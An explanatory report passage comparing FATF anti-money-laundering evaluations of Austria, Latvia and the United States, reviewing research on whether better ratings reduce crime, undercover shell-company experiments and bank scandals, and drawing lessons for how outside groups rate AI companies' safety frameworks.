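FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) explains Austria's results. Austria has a satisfactory law against money laundering, but restrictive interpretations of the offence limited investigations and prosecutions, and the number of cases stayed low. Investigators were good at following the money when they already knew about the underlying crime, such as fraud, but had trouble detecting laundering in other ways. The financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious transactions, lacked resources and paid too little attention to complex and cross-border laundering. Austria also had too few investigators and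 prosecutors to confiscate much criminal property.

Most of these weaknesses would be hard to predict from the Austrian statute, since they lie in staffing, legal interpretation and the choice of cases. However, the assessors gave Austria the highest grade for company ownership, where authorities used its register as a central tool and many businesses also consulted it. In Singapore, investigators generally asked banks and other firms for ownership information instead.

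According to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia*, Latvia's main laundering risk used to come from its role as a regional financial centre that served foreign clients and handled large cross-border flows. By the latest evaluation, the main source was domestic crime, especially the shadow economy, fraud and corruption. The risk that people would use Latvia to evade sanctions on Russia was also growing. MONEYVAL found substantial progress since its 2018 evaluation. Some of the better results may reflect the change in risk, because laundering is easier to control when a country handles a smaller volume of risky foreign money.

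The International Monetary Fund led Austria's evaluation, which FATF's members approved, and MONEYVAL led Latvia's. Both evaluations followed the same Methodology, but part of the seven-outcome difference could still come from how strictly each organisation applied it.

A difference in strictness between the two evaluation teams would have to be large to explain the ratings by itself. The two countries received the same grade on four outcomes, including the highest grade for company ownership. On three others Latvia was one grade ahead, and a slightly more generous team could have produced that gap. On the remaining four, which include financial intelligence and confiscation, Latvia was two grades ahead, with high against Austria's moderate. Some of Austria's faults, such as the small number of cases and the shortage of staff, are facts that another team would probably have noticed too.

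The comparison is weaker elsewhere. Austria received a moderate rating for preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction and Latvia received a high one, but FATF's published summary mentions only effective co-ordination on this subject. Readers cannot tell from it what Austria did worse, or whether MONEYVAL would have been satisfied with the same evidence.

The pass count exaggerates the contrast as well. If low counts as zero, moderate as one, substantial as two and high as three, Austria scores 15 points out of 33 and Latvia 26. Latvia is still well ahead, but it does not have more than three times as many points, as it does passes. Anyone comparing two AI companies should therefore publish the full grades. They should also have the same reviewers assess both companies where possible, or at least a sample of the same evidence.

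### The United States and its ownership law

FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. According to Pycraft, it gave the country the same low rating for the transparency of company ownership as in 2016. Between the two ratings, the United States adopted an ownership law, earned a much better legal grade for it and then exempted most of the companies it covered.

In 2016, FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* described a robust system with serious gaps in timely access to ownership information. Individual states govern company formation, and in most cases neither they nor the federal government collected the names of the real owners. FATF rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, and kept that rating through six follow-up reports.

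Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to close the gap, and it became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The act required companies to name their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury agency. Reporting began on 1 January 2024 and applied to tens of millions of companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

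Less than three months after reporting began, FATF raised the country's grade two levels, from non-compliant to largely compliant. A policy analyst from Canada's federal police reviewed the request with help from FATF's secretariat. Their report, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), compares the wording of the Act and FinCEN's rules with the Recommendation point by point. They noted that companies had to certify their reports and correct errors within 30 days, and faced penalties for wilful violations. They concluded that these rules, together with the reporting deadlines, "should ensure" that the information was accurate and up to date.

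The upgrade was based on a reasonable reading of the rules, but it was a forecast because the analysts had no track record to examine. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) counts 32 satisfactory legal ratings after the upgrade. It states that it does not address progress on effectiveness, and it leaves the next report on implementation to the new evaluation.

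In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting domestic companies from reporting their owners, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they do not have to name owners who are US persons. Cohn (2026), in *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*, reported that FinCEN had also limited federal agencies' access to the information it already held, amid lawsuits and rule changes. Banks lost a database they had hoped would help them check their customers, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*.

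The assessors visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), when the interim exemption was already in force. Pycraft quotes their finding that the reporting system "does not cover domestic legal entities" and reports that they found no checks on the information companies submitted. The assessors compared the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover with an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year under the narrower one. They found that the United States had not shown that the smaller scope was proportionate to the risk. Investigators could still identify owners in complex cases, but scattered information and slow access made it hard to do so systematically.

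FATF lowered the legal grade to partially compliant. No further follow-up report was due between March 2024 and the new evaluation, so the previous grade had stood for more than a year after FinCEN withdrew the requirement for domestic companies. A reader who looked up the United States in early 2026 would have found a satisfactory rating for a system that no longer applied to most American companies. AI companies can change their frameworks more easily than a government agency can change its rules. A rating of a framework's text should therefore name the version it applies to, and the rater should review the rating whenever the company publishes a new version.

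Pycraft reports that the country still received high or substantial ratings for nine of the 11 outcomes, with strengths in financial intelligence, law enforcement, asset recovery and sanctions. The other low rating was for the supervision of non-financial businesses, because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies are still not subject to the full AML rules. Criminals can exploit the country's two very weak areas together, for example by having a lawyer set up an anonymous company.

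These results have been described in very different ways. In November the US Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. After publication, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported that the country was falling short. *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a mature and highly capable system with important gaps. An overall grade would have forced FATF to choose between these descriptions. Separate ratings let readers see the weakness, although a government can still advertise only its good ratings.

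FATF has placed the United States under enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two forms of monitoring, and given it three years to make ownership information available to federal authorities. Meanwhile, FinCEN plans to delete the information about US persons that it collected under the original rule. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports before March 2025. FinCEN argues that deletion protects privacy and information security, and many commenters on the interim rule asked for it. FinCEN has asked the National Archives for authority to destroy reports from companies that are now exempt, and the public comment period closed on 30 November, the day before FATF published its evaluation.

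## Statistical studies of whether better ratings mean less crime

Governments fight money laundering mainly to reduce the crimes that produce the money, so it matters whether crime falls as FATF's ratings improve. Comparing well-rated countries with badly rated ones cannot settle this, because rich countries tend to have better ratings and might have less crime whatever FATF did. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) avoided part of this problem in *No Country for Dirty Money?* by using FATF's timetable.

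### Comparing countries under review with countries that are not

In the rounds that Fracassi and colleagues studied, FATF evaluated each country about once a decade and set the order of evaluations at the start of the round. It mostly kept the previous round's order, but moved countries with poor earlier scores slightly forward. The timing of a country's review therefore did not depend on whether its crime had just risen or fallen.

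The researchers matched each country evaluated in the 2014–2024 round with five others of similar income, population and earlier legal ratings. None of the five was itself evaluated in the period from two years before to four years after the matched country's evaluation. The researchers then compared how crime changed in the two groups. If recorded laundering cases rose by 40% in the evaluated countries and by 10% in the others, they would attribute the difference of about 30 percentage points to the evaluation. Worldwide trends, such as the growth of online fraud, cancel out if they affect both groups equally.

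Evaluations can reduce crime only if they make countries change something, and they do seem to change laws. The researchers put legal ratings on a scale from 1 (non-compliant) to 4 (compliant) and averaged them across countries.

| Point in the cycle | Average legal rating |
|---|---|
| Evaluation, round beginning in 2004 | 2.33 |
| Follow-up, about three years later | 2.77 |
| Next evaluation, about seven years after that | 2.85 |
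| Follow-up, about three years later | 3.19 |

More than 85% of the improvement came in the three years after an evaluation, and very little in the seven years before the next one. FATF revised its standards between the rounds, so stricter grading may have hidden some progress in those seven years. Even so, governments seem to have done most of their legal work while FATF was monitoring them.

The study measures what happens when a country goes through an evaluation. It cannot show whether a better effectiveness rating leads to less crime, because FATF introduced those ratings in the 2014 round, and most countries had received only one set when that round ended. Researchers will be able to compare changes in effectiveness ratings with changes in crime once the current round has covered more countries.

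### More laundering cases, but no clear fall in crime

In the four years after an evaluation, recorded money laundering cases rose by 31% compared with the matched countries. The estimate is imprecise, and the study's figures imply a plausible range of roughly 7% to 75%.

A rise in recorded cases can mean that criminals are laundering more money or that police are catching more launderers. IFC Review's *What Does Success Look Like In The Fight Against Financial Crime?* raises this question about a multi-billion-dollar case that Singapore announced in August 2023, in which the authorities had uncovered the scheme but had not prevented it. Better policing is the likelier explanation for the rise in Fracassi and colleagues' study, since there is no obvious reason why a visit from FATF would encourage laundering. The researchers suggest that new policies improved detection, or that FATF's presence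 pushed governments to enforce laws they already had. If FATF's presence was the main cause, the effect could fade once the assessors lose interest.

The number of cases also doesn't measure their importance, because low-level money mules, like most of those penalised in Singapore, count the same as professional launderers.

Fracassi and colleagues then looked at the crimes that generate dirty money.

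| Area | What they measured | Change after an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic crime | Recorded corruption, bribery, fraud and cyber-fraud | No clear change; fraud rose, but the evidence for this is weak |
| Drugs | Heroin and cocaine prices, people in treatment, overdoses and overdose deaths | No clear change |
| Human trafficking | Prosecutions, convictions, offences, detected victims and people-smuggling cases | No clear change |

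They warn against reading this as proof that AML measures fail. Good measures might deter some criminals while exposing others, so recorded crime could stay level even as actual crime fell. Most of the figures for economic crime and trafficking have this problem because they reflect police work as well as crime. Four years may also be too short for governments to pass and enforce new rules and for criminals to respond. The data are also very noisy. The result for corruption, for instance, is compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 30% to a rise of roughly 20%, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

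The overdose figures are less open to these objections, because they do not depend on how many criminals the police catch. They are also much more precise, and suggest that any fall in overdose deaths is unlikely to be more than about 2%. However, they are estimates of illness and death from drug use, and such estimates may not pick up short-term changes. The drug prices come only from Western Europe.

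Fracassi and colleagues also point out that criminals can move to countries with weaker controls. If a drug gang keeps selling in the same city but launders its profits abroad, tighter controls at home will not affect overdoses in that city. If the gang moves its whole business abroad, crime will fall in the evaluated country and rise elsewhere, so the study could show a benefit even though the world was no safer.

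### Outputs and outcomes

Ronald Pol, a former lawyer who studies AML policy, argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) that FATF does not really measure effectiveness, because most of what it calls "outcomes" are outputs and activities. An output is a completed activity, such as an arrest or an inspection, while an outcome is a change in the world, such as less crime. Pol accepts that police need to make arrests and seize assets, but he does not think arrest and seizure figures show whether police are preventing crime.

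For example, the 2013 Methodology's Immediate Outcome for supervision, as worded in the Isle of Man Government's *11 Immediate Outcomes alternative text*, requires that supervisors "appropriately supervise, monitor and regulate" businesses in line with their risks. This describes what supervisors do, so a country could inspect the right firms, correct their mistakes and earn a good rating while criminals laundered as much money as before.

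Immediate Outcome 7 is a less clear-cut case because it covers both outputs, such as investigations and prosecutions, and whether penalties deter criminals. Assessors cannot count the people who decided against laundering money, so they have to infer deterrence from evidence such as the size of the penalties.

In *Ron Pol details his research*, an article for a New Zealand news site, Pol anticipates the objection that AML rules are meant to stop laundering, not crime in general. He answers that a vast and expensive system would have little point if it did not reduce the harm from serious crime. His answer is persuasive about the policy's purpose, but less so as a guide to rating countries. Drug crime also depends on demand, policing and events abroad, so a country with excellent AML controls could see crime rise for reasons its financial supervisors cannot influence. FATF therefore has good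 reason to assess things that governments control, but readers may mistakenly take "substantial effectiveness" to mean that crime has fallen.

### The claim that AML affects under 0.1% of criminal money

Pol (2020) also tried to estimate the effect on criminals directly, and concluded in *Anti-money laundering* that the policy has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. According to Pol's main figures, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion.

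Other estimates are higher, though still small. The United Nations put the worldwide interception rate at 0.2% in 2011, and Europol, the EU's police agency, put the European rate at 1.1% in 2016. Pol's earlier work, using countries' own data, found rates between 0.1% and 3.3%. The highest was for New Zealand, whose figures left out important kinds of criminal income.

Neither number behind the 0.1% is reliable. Pol's article cites an evaluation showing that forfeitures in the United States alone came to between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion in 2014, more than the $3 billion given for the whole world. The global total looks low, although forfeitures vary from year to year and the two figures may count different things. Total criminal income is even harder to establish. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes a survey by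 Anna Popik-Mazur, of the University of Warsaw, which found no generally accepted way to measure illicit finance.

Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive. The broader point is more reliable than the exact percentage, because even if authorities intercepted ten times as much, criminals would still keep about 99% of the money.

But interception is a poor measure of what AML policy achieves, because it leaves out deterrence. If the rules prevented half of all profitable crime and the police then seized 0.1% of the proceeds from the rest, the interception rate would still be 0.1%, even though the policy would be a major success. The rate also leaves out the extra trouble and expense for criminals who have to find more complicated ways to hide their money. But it could also overstate the policy's effect, because some of the seized money may come from ordinary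 police work that would have succeeded without AML rules.

The comparison with compliance costs has the same flaw. Recovered money is only one benefit, and a government might reasonably spend more than it recovers if the spending prevented enough trafficking or fraud. Pol has shown that seizures alone cannot justify the cost, but not that the other benefits are too small to justify it.

There is some evidence that criminals react to enforcement. Fracassi and colleagues cite Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2020), who found that deposits by criminal entities fell when Colombia tightened AML enforcement. Lending to unrelated businesses also fell. The drop in criminal deposits is closer to a real outcome than a count of inspections is, but the money may have gone elsewhere.

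### Other researchers' verdicts

Pol also argued that extending the rules to lawyers, accountants and estate agents would achieve little, because countries that already covered them, such as Britain, intercepted no more criminal money than countries that did not, such as Australia. Suzanne Snively of the anti-corruption group Transparency International replied, in a report by New Zealand's public broadcaster (RNZ, 2018), that it was unrealistic to expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, but that the changes had at least raised awareness of corruption. Greater awareness is a modest return for such a costly system, but it is a possible benefit that Pol's comparison could not detect.

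Researchers who make less sweeping claims than Pol are also critical. Pol quotes Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), who wrote that FATF's evaluations bear little resemblance to evaluation in the social-science sense of finding out how well a policy achieves its goals. They called the system "highly cost-inefficient" and said it had failed to produce credible evidence of its effectiveness. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, found the regime complicated, expensive and seemingly "far from effective", but noted that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

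Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but they did find evidence that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), they drew on American findings that suspicious transaction reports often add details or corroborating evidence to investigations of drug traffickers, human smugglers and other criminals.

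These two findings are compatible. A bank's report may help convict a trafficker, but a rival may then take over the business, leaving the drug trade as large as before. The conviction still has value, which an evaluation that measured only total crime would not capture.

Nazzari and Reuter consider how difficult and expensive laundering is, which also suggests using launderers' prices as a measure between outputs, such as inspections, and crime rates. If controls work, launderers should face more risk and charge more. Researchers would struggle to collect those prices, but a sustained rise would be better evidence that controls work than another increase in inspections.

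### Pressure from markets

FATF cannot force a country to change its laws, but banks and investors can give it a financial reason to do so. A country on one of FATF's public lists may lose foreign investment, access to financial markets, and the foreign banks that handle its international payments. Fracassi and colleagues cite Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), which found that listing significantly reduced a country's cross-border liabilities, broadly the money it owes to foreigners.

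Evaluations may have economic effects even without a listing. Fracassi and colleagues estimate that foreign direct investment rose by about 8% in the four years after an evaluation, while trade fell by almost 4%. They suggest that investors value a stronger financial system, whereas extra checks make ordinary trade slower and more expensive. These estimates are somewhat uncertain because trade and investment were already following different trends in the two groups of countries being compared before the evaluations.

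Market pressure can also hurt countries that cannot meet the standard. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that South Sudan has had trouble obtaining international finance, and has received less development aid, because it cannot comply with FATF's Recommendations. Such countries then have less money for the investigators and supervisors they need.

### Manipulation and bias

Countries that fear being blacklisted have a reason to make their figures look better. *Strategies to avoid blacklisting* (Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger, 2019) models this using statistics on how often banks and other businesses report suspected laundering. Countries count these reports differently, so they have room to adjust their statistics strategically to avoid the list. The model offers one explanation for why blacklists repeatedly become empty, which is that countries may get off them by changing what they count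 as well as by improving. The paper recommends common standards for reporting suspicions.

Deleanu (2017), in *Do Countries Consistently Engage in Misinforming the International Community*, looked for signs of manipulation in AML figures that EU countries supplied for 2003 to 2010. Deleanu compared the figures with Benford's law, a pattern found in many naturally occurring datasets, where about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented or adjusted figures often break this pattern. Deleanu found anomalies consistent with manipulation by countries that had the motive and opportunity, but did not regard them as conclusive proof. Inconsistent record-keeping could also produce anomalies.

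The ratings may also be unfair. Fracassi and colleagues found that richer and larger countries received better ratings for both laws and effectiveness. This could reflect bias, or these countries may more easily afford an AML system. To separate bias from ability, researchers could ask several teams to grade the same evidence without knowing which country it came from.

Blacklists have drawn more direct criticism. *Secrecy strategies*, a study of offshore finance, cites research describing them as political documents that lack objective criteria, and notes that many of the listed places are small post-colonial states with little influence. That research concerns blacklists in general, so it does not show that FATF's assessors give biased grades. A body could grade countries fairly and still punish them selectively.

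Outside ratings of AI companies could create similar pressures. If investors or customers cared about a rating, companies would have more reason to improve, but also more reason to choose flattering figures. An assessor would need to define each figure in advance and check some of the records behind it.

### Evidence of changed behaviour and evidence of reduced harm

The statistical evidence is much stronger on governments' behaviour than on crime. Laws and laundering cases changed soon after evaluations, and official records show both changes. The harm from crime is harder to study because it has many causes and criminals hide much of it, but governments have also failed to measure what they could. The Regulatory Review describes a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, which found that the effectiveness of US agencies' joint work against illicit finance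 was unknown because the agencies had no overall shared goal and did not collect or assess the necessary performance information.

This is a difficulty for FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to make the rules for American banks focus less on procedures and more on outcomes. Banks would have more freedom to choose where to concentrate their efforts, and regulators would act only against serious or systemic failures. The proposal addresses a common criticism of AML rules, but regulators will need a good measure of outcomes to know whether banks are using that freedom well.

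Researchers could not easily repeat Fracassi and colleagues' study with AI companies. That study had ratings for more than 190 countries and territories, while METR's list has twelve AI companies, and AI catastrophes should be too rare for researchers to compare harm. An assessor could still test whether assessment changes behaviour by setting the order of reviews in advance and recording the same facts about every company before and after. These facts might include how long before release a company finishes its safety tests and how many serious faults it fixes.

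## Undercover tests and scandals in well-rated countries

Researchers can pose as customers to see whether businesses follow a particular AML rule, which is a more direct test than crime rates. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the rule that firms which set up companies must find out who will really own them. They asked for shell companies, which have no real business of their own, though most are legal.

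### Asking for an anonymous company

In the early 2010s the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed 3,773 firms in 182 countries, making 7,466 approaches in all. Each consultant wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit legal liability and keep business confidential. Almost every email asked what identity documents the firm would need.

In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. Other versions mentioned FATF's rules, offered extra money for confidentiality, or made the customer look like a corruption or terrorism risk. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in the replies should come from the wording rather than the kind of firm that received it.

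A firm fully complied only if it demanded a certified copy of a photo identity document, such as a passport. Of the firms that replied, 48% offered a company without asking for proper identification, including 22% that asked for no identification at all. The other 52% includes refusals, and only about a quarter of replies came from firms that demanded certified documents.

The table gives results for the international sample, as a percentage of all approaches. The researchers tested most American firms separately.

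| Version of the email | No identification | Some, not certified | Certified | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Mentions FATF's rules | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Mentions rules and penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offers extra money | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
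| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |

Mentioning the international rules in the email did not make firms more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. But when emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, the share offering a company without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Still, only ten replies to about 3,000 approaches to American firms demanded certified documents, as the full standard requires.

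The many unanswered emails are harder to interpret, because a firm might ignore a customer it distrusts. The researchers therefore wrote again to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. About nine in ten did not answer, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with suspicion. But suspicion probably does explain much of the difference between versions of the original email. Firms left the corruption version unanswered 9 percentage points more often than the ordinary one, and the terrorism version 13 points more often.

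This also changes the meaning of one of the study's more worrying results, that fewer firms demanded certified documents from the apparently corrupt customer than from the ordinary one. Among firms that replied, the shares were almost the same, at 33% for the apparently corrupt customer and 34% for the ordinary one. Some firms seem to have screened out the risky customer by not replying, while the rest treated the two alike. Treating them alike is still a failure, because FATF expects firms to examine risky customers more closely.

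The evidence that firms would break the rules for money is mixed too. Offering firms extra money reduced the share of firms that demanded certified documents, but the share that demanded nothing did not rise.

### Rich countries and tax havens

On average, a customer would have had to approach about eight firms in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens before one offered a company without requiring identification. Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States ranked near the bottom, while Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas ranked near the top.

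*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed part of the same experiment and found that firms in tax havens demanded certified documents in response to 36.5% of approaches, compared with about 13% in rich countries and 10% in developing ones. Tax havens therefore did best on both this measure and the original study's, but developing countries beat rich ones only on the original study's. This makes the original study's suggestion that poor countries enforce the rules better than rich ones less secure than its finding about havens.

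Havens may do well because many depend on selling companies to foreigners, and FATF blacklisting could ruin that business. Regulation also seems to help, since firms in several countries that regulate company formation had near-perfect records. The United States did not license company formation firms.

Allred and colleagues also compared firms' behaviour with FATF's ratings. A country's grade for company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation between countries, and its grades for two related rules explained almost none. The grades predate the 2013 reform, so this comparison does not test the current system, but it suggests that someone choosing where to buy an anonymous company would have learned little from FATF's reports.

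### The later experiments

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Many countries had tightened their ownership laws in the meantime.

| Share of approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Some, not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
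| Certified | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |

The researchers call their comparison tentative because the two rounds used different lists of firms. Refusals rose, which may mean that some firms had become more careful, but any improvement looks small for ten years of new laws. Public ownership registers were the main reform of the period, but many contained unchecked company filings, including Britain's, which listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

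Written rules were somewhat related to practice. The same paper scored countries' laws on financial secrecy and money laundering as they stood in 2010. The scores explained about 17% of the variation in how well firms complied in the first round. Firms in the United States did much worse than would be expected from the country's laws.

In a companion experiment, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies and sought accounts for them from 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Some companies came from places with a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, and others from low-risk places such as New Zealand. Banks were more likely to ignore or refuse companies from places with a high risk of terrorist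 financing, but otherwise the level of risk made almost no difference.

Nor did banks show much more interest in companies that claimed higher annual revenues, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks may be following habits and standard procedures without weighing either risk or reward. If so, higher fines might achieve less than changing those procedures.

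### What an unannounced test can show

A firm that expects an inspector can tidy its files and send its best-informed staff to the interview. The firms in these experiments thought they were dealing with a customer, so their replies are better evidence of what they normally do. They also could not choose which cases the researchers saw, and unannounced tests of AI safeguards would share this advantage.

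Sending similar requests everywhere also let researchers count both successes and failures, so they could calculate a success rate. Police records show how many anonymous companies investigators have found, but not how many requests firms turned down.

However, the tests covered only the first step of one obligation. A firm passed if it asked for a certified passport copy, even if it would have accepted a forgery. An inspector could check how the firm verifies documents and whether it watches for suspicious behaviour later. The researchers also stopped before buying anything. In an earlier study, Sharman had continued to the final step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements along the way, so stopping early probably did not distort the results much.

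The list of firms came largely from internet searches. Firms that avoid publicity may be more willing to break the rules, in which case the experiment understates the problem. The experiment also cannot show how much crime anonymous companies make possible. A criminal needs only one willing firm, in any country, so even a large improvement in average compliance might make little difference to someone prepared to send 50 emails.

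The method deceives firms that never agreed to take part. The researchers obtained approval from an ethics board and estimated that each reply took a few minutes. They argued that firms would not answer honestly if asked directly whether they broke the rules. They also destroyed the information that identified individual firms, which protected the people involved but also prevented regulators from following up the worst replies. A regulator running its own tests would have to decide in advance whether to measure behaviour or punish it.

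### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Scandals offer another check on official assessments, because they can expose what inspectors missed. The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, served thousands of customers from Russia and other former Soviet republics. Estonia's financial supervisor was responsible for AML inspections at the branch, while its counterpart, the Danish FSA, supervised the bank as a whole. The table draws mainly on the Danish FSA's (2019) account of its own role.

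| Date | What supervisors and evaluators concluded |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Russia's central bank warned about Russian customers. Estonia's supervisor found deficiencies and ordered improvements, but Danske told the Danes there was no problem |
| 2009 | Estonia's supervisor found that the branch had followed its order properly |
| 2012 | Estonia's supervisor raised concerns. The Danes reviewed the bank's description of its procedures and provisionally judged them satisfactory |
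| 2013 | After another Russian warning, Estonia's supervisor examined documents on the suspect customers and found no significant breaches |
| November 2013 | International evaluators visited Estonia and judged its supervision "broadly sound" |
| 2014 | Two Estonian inspections found significant weaknesses |

The evaluators, from the European regional body MONEYVAL, visited in what was probably the worst year. Consultants hired by the bank found that up to €26 billion of non-resident money passed through the branch in 2013, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report alleges Danske Bank’s Estonian branch handled up to €26bn* (2018). Estonia's economy had produced €17 billion the year before. A flow that large through one branch deserved close attention, even though not all of the money was criminal.

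The 2014 inspections led the bank to replace the branch's managers and close the department that handled most of these customers. The bank did not begin a full review of past transactions until 2017. The resulting investigation, Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), covered 87 million payments and about 15,000 customers, according to JD Supra's *Danske Bank CEO Resigns*. The bank admitted it had reacted "too late and too slowly".

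Estonia and Denmark describe the supervisors' work differently, and both supervisors had reputations to protect. *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, published by Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank, states that the Estonian supervisor found serious shortcomings from 2007 onwards and informed the Danes five times. The Danish account confirms several of these contacts, but adds that the Estonians were satisfied in 2009 and saw no need for immediate action in 2013.

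Part of the explanation is that branch staff apparently hid the violations from both head office and the Estonian supervisor. The Danish supervisor asked follow-up questions, but the bank sometimes answered without checking the facts properly. The Estonian supervisor looked at individual customers in 2013 and still found no significant breaches. An inspector who relies on the inspected organisation's documents can be deceived by people willing to falsify or withhold them.

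The case is weaker evidence against FATF's effectiveness ratings, because MONEYVAL's *Report on Fourth Assessment Visit* (2014) still used the older method. The evaluators also warned that customers from certain neighbouring countries were among the highest risks, that the rules on monitoring unusually large transactions were deficient, and that penalties for breaches were "very low". They identified the right kind of danger but did not find out how much of it was already inside one bank.

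### Singapore's S$3 billion case

In August 2023 Singapore's police arrested ten foreign nationals in a money laundering case that eventually involved more than S$3 billion in seized or frozen assets. The suspects had placed much of their money in bank accounts and property, so the country's controls had failed to keep it out. But some of the controls had worked, though late, since the police had followed up suspected forged documents and banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

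In July 2025 Singapore's central bank fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million for failings connected with the case. Most already had suitable policies but had applied them poorly or inconsistently. Some had not properly followed up doubts about where a client's wealth came from. A review of written procedures would probably have missed this gap between policy and practice.

FATF's 2016 evaluation of Singapore rated the prosecution of money laundering and banks' precautions against it as moderately effective, so the scandal is consistent with what FATF had already found. The scandal would be stronger evidence against the ratings if FATF had judged those areas highly effective.

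In 2026 the assessors rated Singapore substantially effective on its financial firms, although FATF noted that enforcement actions remained relatively few. They gave the same rating for asset recovery. Singapore had seized close to S$6.3 billion over the review period, largely in a few big cases. The 2023 case could account for nearly half of that.

A country can therefore get credit for recovering money it should have kept out. The credit is reasonable, because seizing S$3 billion is much better than leaving it with criminals. But a rise in total seizures is as ambiguous as a rise in laundering cases. To interpret it, assessors would need to know how long the money had been in the country and how many warnings banks had missed before the police acted.

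### Why dirty money goes to well-rated countries

By February 2019, FATF and its regional bodies had evaluated 70 countries for effectiveness. Transparency International's *Stopping Dirty Money* (2019) converted the grades to percentages and found only nine countries above 50%, among them Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK scored highest, which dismayed anti-corruption groups there, and they pointed to multiple shortcomings in FATF's review. The Basel Institute on Governance reports the broader criticism that many countries with high ratings for both laws and effectiveness are favourite places to launder, keep and spend dirty money.

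A well-rated country can have better controls than others and still let in more criminal money. Criminals want safe banks, reliable courts and valuable property for the same reasons other investors do. Suppose they try to move $100 billion through a large financial centre and $1 billion through a small one. If the large centre stops 40% and the small one 10%, the large centre has much better controls but still lets in $60 billion, compared with $0.9 billion for the small one. Scandals will also come to light more often where police and journalists are good at finding them.

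Size does not explain every well-rated country's poor results, however. The shell company experiment sent similar requests everywhere and measured the share that succeeded, so a large financial centre did not look worse just because it attracted more customers. Britain, Australia and the United States still did badly. All three were among Transparency International's nine high scorers, but so was Israel, where no firm in the experiment offered to set up a company without identification.

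The American result fits FATF's own low rating for company ownership there, a weakness that the country's average score hid.

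## Scoring AI safety frameworks by their text

The outside groups that rate AI companies cannot send in trained inspectors or put the burden of proof on the company, as FATF does, so they work mostly from published material. SaferAI, a French non-profit specialising in risk management, scores only the safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes a grading method that also considers whether companies will follow their frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades companies on a much wider range of evidence, of which the framework is only one part.

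### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, covers twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. For an earlier edition, in 2024, SaferAI used everything a company had published, including research papers and model cards, the reports that accompany new models. It then narrowed the evidence to the frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped, and because the broader evidence would have favored companies that publish a lot.

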